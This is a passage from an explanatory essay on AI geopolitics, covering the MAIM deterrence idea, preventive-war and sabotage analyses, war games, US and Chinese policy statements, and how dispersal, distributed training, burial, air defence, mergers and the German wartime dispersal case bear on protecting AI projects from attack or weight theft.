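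Fear of retaliation is unlikely to prevent milder attacks such as covert sabotage, because states already spy on each other and break into each other's networks without starting wars. The reader who commented on Delaney's review gave about a 95 percent chance that China would use the milder methods and about a 20 percent chance that it would attack directly. China has a particular reason to avoid long-range missiles, because the United States might not be able to tell whether one carried a nuclear warhead.

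A war that began for other reasons would weaken this protection. Ukraine struck data centres in nuclear-armed Russia in 2026, when the two countries were already at war. Delaney suggests that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

Mazarr thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Attackers who wanted only a short delay could choose fewer targets, but they would take much of the same risk for a smaller gain.

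### Preventive war and mutual sabotage

Burdette and Demelash, political scientists at RAND, have examined the same choice without assuming that MAIM is right. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they ask what would tempt a state to go to war over AI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 430*, they conclude that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI".

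Clark thinks people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they convince leaders that AI will be extremely powerful, but will leave leaders unprepared if they keep quiet. MAIM has the same difficulty, because it can't restrain anyone until leaders are frightened enough to make threats and to believe them.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty about what advanced AI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to prevent a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

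A more mathematical study treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose each country gets 3 units if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Each country is better off choosing sabotage, whether its rival refrains (4 instead of 3) or sabotages too (2 instead of 1). Both therefore choose it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

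RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which uses invented numbers, reaches the same result for a race played once. Both countries settle on sabotage even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Later versions of the model add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the competition less stable. The model supports MAIM's idea that states would sabotage each other, but its states do so constantly instead of being restrained by the threat.

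### War games

Exercises in which people play the governments and companies give some idea of how such a contest might go. One of the best known is Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The game's facilitators reviewed 43 games and reported that teams often made international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

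The most relevant result comes from MIRI's essay, whose author had seen several tabletop exercises, including one based on AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and the author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

This matches the constant low-level sabotage in RAND's model. But it is one person's experience of a few games, and the outcome depends partly on how much damage the organisers allow an attack to do. Players also know that nobody will die if they misjudge the other side, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

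RAND has run a more formal exercise, in which four groups went through the same scenario. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. The attack was not aimed at an AI project, so the exercise doesn't test MAIM, but a similar one could. Organisers could give only some groups an agreed escalation ladder, then compare how often a limited attack on a data centre led to a wider war with and without one.

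### Should states stay vulnerable?

Predicting that states will threaten each other's projects is different from arguing that they should keep those projects easy to attack. Someone could think MAIM likely and still regard it as a disaster to avoid. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues for preserving the vulnerability even as technology changes. The commenter suggests that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated, reveal how much they have and leave it unfortified, because each would feel safer knowing it could stop the other.

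Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a route to cooperation. Governments are unlikely to trust a promise to slow down unless they can verify it and stop anyone who breaks it, and the threat gives them a reason to build ways to verify it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He thinks peace held because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He instead wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and make their societies and infrastructure more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026)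 likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand an attack.

A promise not to attack would be hard to rely on if one side came to believe it was about to be dominated. But Mazarr's approach would still help if the promise were broken, because an attack would do less damage to a resilient project. If MAIM failed, both countries would be left with exposed projects and well-prepared plans for attacking each other's.

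MAIM's security requirements also conflict. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of protection for AI projects, so that rivals could monitor the projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from terrorists. Developers would need defences that stop criminals but let in Chinese or American intelligence, and a weakness left open for spies could also let in others.

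The choice depends on values as well as predictions. According to Delaney, people who think safe superintelligence is almost impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Those who fear nuclear war more will want to avoid attacks altogether. Wildeford and Delaney add that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, which some Americans would not want.

### What governments have said

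Official statements provide little evidence that MAIM is already in operation. In July 2025, the White House published its main AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and China proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects or agreed to leave its own projects unprotected.

In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either the American or the Chinese government expected a sudden and decisive shift in power. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. A state's silence about sabotage doesn't prove that it has no plans, but a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

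The idea of attacking AI projects has moved closer to mainstream American policy debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, urges the US government to consider espionage, cyberattacks and preventive military strikes if China looks likely to reach human-level AI first. Stokes wants agencies such as the National Security Agency to work out in advance what intelligence would justify such a step. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight called strikes based on what Chinese data centres might do in future "the height of recklessness".

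Stokes no longer speaks for the government, and his proposal that the United States stop China while continuing its own work is closer to a bid for dominance than to mutual restraint. In September 2026, after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help either side explain a limited attack or a false alarm, but the announcement set no red lines for AI development.

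## Does spreading a project over many sites or organisations make it safer?

Spreading a project over many sites makes it harder to destroy, but it also makes the model weights easier to steal if every site holds a copy. Suppose a project has ten sites, and attempts on different sites succeed or fail independently. If an attack on each site has an 80 percent chance of disabling it, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, compared with 80 percent for a project with only one site. A thief needs to breach only one site to take the weights. If the chance of breaching each site is 10 percent, the chance of breaching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

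The 11 percent chance of losing all ten sites makes dispersal look better than it is. An attacker who struck all ten would still disable eight on average, and would have an 88 percent chance of disabling at least seven. The main benefit of ten sites is that the attacker has to mount ten attacks. An attacker who can mount only three can disable at most 30 percent of the project's compute, and would disable 24 percent on average.

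### Shared weaknesses

Sites that belong to one project are rarely independent. They often run the same management software and use cooling controllers from the same supplier, and the same engineers often have remote access to all of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw, or recruits an insider, that works at every site at once. The chance of losing all ten sites then rises from 11 to about 15 percent. With twenty sites, it rises from 1 to about 6 percent, and adding more sites could not bring it below 5 percent.

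Shared systems have the opposite effect on the risk of theft. If each of ten sites has a 10 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 65 percent when the risks are independent, but 10 percent when the same flaw exposes all ten or none. A project could therefore use one closely guarded system for its weights at every site, but buy its power and cooling equipment from several suppliers.

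Not every site needs the whole model. *Agora* (2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a small model whose developers divided its layers among computers connected over the internet. A thief who breached one of those computers would get only a fragment, which is useless by itself. But if an attacker destroyed every computer that held a particular fragment, training would stop until the developers restored it from a backup. The weights also usually come together again wherever the finished model runs.

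### Training one model at several sites

Chips in a training run normally have to exchange adjustments after every step. One way to do this between distant sites is to build a much faster network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each step would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

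The links between neighbouring sites would have to carry 6 petabits per second. Microsoft's network for joining its AI sites carries up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of that, according to the technical notes in *Multicluster training*. But Epoch's hypothetical model is far larger than any known one, and a smaller model would need less bandwidth. NVIDIA reports training a model with 340 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of single-site speed.

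A training run whose sites exchange updates after every step has to wait whenever one site fails. If each of the 23 sites had a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, at least one would be down on about 21 percent of days. Spreading a run over many sites without changing the training method could therefore make it easier to interrupt.

The other approach is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The sites then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result. Suppose a training step takes five seconds and the sites need 40 seconds to exchange a full set of updates for a two-terabyte model. If they exchange after every step, the chips sit idle for 40 of every 45 seconds. If they exchange after every 100 steps, the chips are idle for 40 of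 every 540 seconds, about 7 percent of the time. Newer versions send the model in pieces while training continues, which eliminates most of the remaining idle time.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes the version most relevant to an attack. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which combines the pieces as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, then sends back the result. If a site fails, the others carry on, and it can rejoin later. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips in eight separate groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work.

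*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) compares that 88 percent with 27 percent for conventional training. The 27 percent seems to be for a system that can't keep training without its failed chips. The paper gives 58 percent for one that can, which is a fairer comparison. The simulated failures were also random, whereas an attacker would choose what to hit. If an attacker destroyed the synchroniser, the sites would train separately and their copies of the model would diverge until the developer started another synchroniser.

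The Google team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with the conventional one.

Weights are harder to guard when a model is trained across many sites, each of which holds a full copy and regularly sends parts of it elsewhere. A 2-gigabit-per-second line can carry a model of 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, in about a minute and a half. Developers who limit how fast data can leave a site, as Anthropic does to slow down thieves, would have to make an exception for training traffic. Encryption protects the data on the line, but not on a compromised computer at either end.

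### How much efficiency is lost

The efficiency loss grows with the number of sites, mainly because copies of the model trained on different data drift apart, and averaging many of them wastes some of the work. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates this loss for a developer trying to evade regulation. He assumes very small sites, most with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, and ordinary 100-megabit internet connections.

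| Number of small sites | Share of the computing that counts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80 percent |
| 7 | 60 percent |
| 34 | 37 percent |
| 101 | 26 percent |
| 625 | 15 percent |

Rahman estimates that 4,706 small sites, with $3.8 billion of hardware, could do more raw computing than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, at 39 percent efficiency. But small sites have little memory, so the model would have to be smaller than is ideal for that much training. He calculates that a conventional run could produce an equally good model with about a fifth of the computing. Dividing the model between sites reduces this loss.

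These figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments, and Rahman says they are typically pessimistic. They also apply to a project that is trying to hide. A company with ten large campuses and its own fibre would lose much less, probably closer to Epoch's 5 percent than to Rahman's 74 percent for 101 sites. Bombing thousands of small sites would be almost impossible, but a project that relied on them would fall behind competitors that didn't.

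### The largest runs so far

Companies have already trained important models in more than one building. OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring buildings. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio joins several buildings into one system, and Meta has used the site's first stage to train new models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Neighbouring buildings give some protection against a fire or a single drone, but a larger attack could reach all of them.

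Training over the ordinary internet is much less advanced. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, which its developers call substantially larger than earlier models trained this way. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text (Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026)). Anyone with the right hardware could join, so software scored each participant's updates and chose which ones to use. A company might want a similar check on its own sites, because tampering at one site could affect the whole model.

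A later model, Orion-100B, has 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, a promotional article, calls its training the largest decentralised run ever announced and puts its speed at about 65 percent of centralised training. But the AI company 0G cites an earlier method tested on a 107-billion-parameter model. Parameter count is a poor guide to the computing power used. Orion-100B used 48 A100 chips in five data centres, roughly equal to 15 H100s, and Colossus 2 has nearly 100,000 times as much computing power.

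Macrocosmos, which developed Orion-100B, explains that if every participant has to hold the whole model, the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Covenant's participants needed machines that cost about $50 an hour. Orion's needed only one A100 each, which doesn't have enough memory for the whole model, so each participant held only part of it.

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computing used in training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year. Computing for leading runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. Epoch considers it technically possible to train a leading model over the internet, but thinks decentralised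 developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

Answering users' questions is much easier to spread across sites. In September 2026 Google reported a test with about 17,000 machines in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe (ITmedia's *「GPUが余っている。だが遅い」はなぜ起こる？*). When one region's memory filled past a set level, software sent new requests to another region. Throughput was less than 1 percent lower than when requests went directly to a local cluster. The same software could redirect customers' requests after an attack, though the surviving regions would need spare chips to handle them.

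Most companies that spread out their training do so to get electricity. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses while they can find enough power, because long networks add permits, engineering work and points of failure. Power shortages may force them to spread out anyway. The Tom's Hardware article *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link distant data centres, though long connections still bring delays and congestion. If this trend continues, projects will become harder to destroy as a side effect.

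### Burial, air defence and spares

A project could also protect its sites by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think an underground data centre could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long, so if an ordinary site takes 18 months, a buried one would open three to six years later. The record for a single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 36-fold in three years. The owner could install the newest chips at the end of construction, but could not easily enlarge the caverns or the cooling system.

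Burial might be more practical where the threat is drones rather than large bombs. Combs reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects Iran's attacks to lead to underground data centres in the Gulf. Soliman also says that Ukraine has doubled its data centre capacity while under attack. But a buried site still needs power lines, cables and a way to release its heat at the surface. It may make more sense to bury the hardest-to-replace equipment and backups of the weights.

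Air defence has to work nearly every time. If it stops 90 percent of drones and an attacker sends 20, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one gets through. Those 20 drones would cost $400,000 at $20,000 each, while a single interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million, though Ukraine also uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues say that data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles.

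Dispersal also makes air defence more expensive. A Patriot battery costs roughly $1 billion, about 3 percent of the cost of Colossus 2. An owner with one such site might consider that worthwhile, but an owner who divided the same chips among ten sites would have to buy ten batteries or leave some sites undefended.

Dispersal helps most by reducing the spare capacity a project needs. A project with one site needs a second of the same size to replace it, while a project with ten equal sites can cover the loss of any one site by building an eleventh, which adds about 10 percent to the cost. Reserving capacity abroad, as MiroHost did, puts it further from the attacker but within reach of another government. The project would also need permission to send chips and weights there.

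Keeping spare parts would cost even less. If large transformers cost about $5 million each, ten spares would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of Colossus 2 and might save years of waiting for replacements. They would have to be stored away from the substation, since an attack that destroys it could also destroy spares beside it. Owners who use the same transformers at all their sites can share a smaller stock, but a design fault would then affect every site.

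### German industry in 1943–44

Germany's experience in the Second World War shows the benefits and drawbacks of dispersal. Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that collected German production records and questioned people who had run the war economy.

Before August 1943, factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which aircraft, vehicles and machines needed. After the first American raid, output there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost about 60 bombers in a second raid in October and stayed away for four months. During that time, Germany moved production elsewhere, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and drew on its stocks. Recovery was easier because the bombs had damaged the machines much less than the buildings. Production had recovered by autumn 1944,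 and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

The aircraft industry spread out even further. Germany planned to divide 27 main complexes among more than 700 smaller plants, though only about 300 of them seem to have started work. In February 1944 the Allies bombed the main aircraft factories, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. Dispersal doesn't explain all of this increase, because factories also worked longer hours and Germany made more fighters, which take less work to build than bombers.

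Moving so many factories interrupted production and scattered skilled workers and managers. It also made the industry more dependent on the railways, because parts had to travel between plants. When the Allies concentrated their attacks on transport from autumn 1944, the dispersed plants could no longer supply each other reliably. The Survey considered these attacks decisive in the collapse of the German economy.

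Some industries were too difficult to disperse in time. Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a small number of large plants, which produced about 316,000 tons a month before the Allies began attacking them in May 1944. By September, output had fallen to 17,000 tons. Germany had more aircraft than ever but too little fuel to fly them or train new pilots.

Chip factories may be AI's closest equivalent to the aircraft's fuel supply. A project could spread its data centres over fifty towns and still depend on TSMC for chips. The comparison is imperfect, because installed chips keep working for years, while an aircraft stops flying when its fuel runs out. The fibre between sites is the equivalent of the railways. Training methods like DiLoCo make a project less dependent on it, since a site that loses its connection for an hour can keep training.

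### One project or several

A project can be spread over many sites while one organisation keeps control of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute and in how many places. One company trained Grok 3 in one place and another trained GPT-4.5 in several, while many contributors in many places trained the smaller INTELLECT-1. Sharing control can keep power from concentrating, but it also makes a run harder to detect and shut down, both for a foreign enemy and for a government with a good reason to stop it.

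A merger would let AI companies share computing capacity after an attack, although their data centres would stay where they are. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 90 percent of its compute in Memphis. If it had merged with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Memphis sites would have made up about 11 percent of their combined 5.1 million H100-equivalents. The companies could get much of the same protection by agreeing in advance to rent each other capacity in an emergency. Without such an agreement, each might prefer to keep its chips for itself rather than help a competitor.

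It is less clear whether a merger would prevent theft. Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, think a merged project could have better security, but might also grow larger and so have more to protect.

A reader objected that, with the same resources, a merger should make a project easier to protect, because staff would check one set of software libraries instead of three. The reply was that resources might not stay the same, since a government that wanted to beat China might replace three companies of 100 people each with a project of 1,000.

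Suppose each employee has a 0.1 percent chance per year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one helps in a given year is about 26 percent with 300 employees and 63 percent with 1,000. But if only 50 of the 1,000 can access the weights, the chance that at least one of them helps is about 5 percent. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of employees, and separate companies can restrict access too.

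Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a national project might attract foreign attacks earlier, before its defences are ready. The same reader doubted that early theft would matter much, since a model that is neither dangerous nor able to automate research is worth little to a thief. That is a good point about the first stolen model, but an intruder who got in early might stay until the models were worth more, and strong security might still not be in place by then.

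A merged project's better security should discourage China as well as weaker thieves, but the merger could also make China more determined. Suppose merging halved the chance that each theft attempt succeeds, from 10 to 5 percent. We would still expect more successful thefts if the number of attempts more than doubled. Nobody knows how China would react, and it already has strong reasons to target American developers.

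A merger might also speed up American development by pooling the companies' chips, but China could respond by combining its own projects. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think the US might never gain the wider lead that some supporters of centralisation expect. Bureaucracy and the lack of competition might also slow a single project down. If it were ahead, its leaders would in principle have time to pause for safety, but pausing might be politically difficult for a project created to beat China.

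Their strongest objection is that centralising could concentrate power, because a single project could keep its most capable AI to itself. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best systems to the public. A government could require the single project to sell access, but could later drop that rule. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good. They say they could be wrong, for example if only a single project could be made secure enough.

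They also doubt that economics will force projects to merge. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers could share the market and both make a profit. Governments could then choose whether to merge the projects or keep them separate.

Some arrangements fall between one project and several. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could train and test the basic models, then share them with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would keep some competition, but the most valuable weights would still start in one organisation. They also suggest the government could provide or require strong security at several separate companies. It could review a software library once for all of them, which would answer much of the reader's case for a merger. The companies would have to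 let officials see more of their work, which would make it easier for the government to take control of one of them later.
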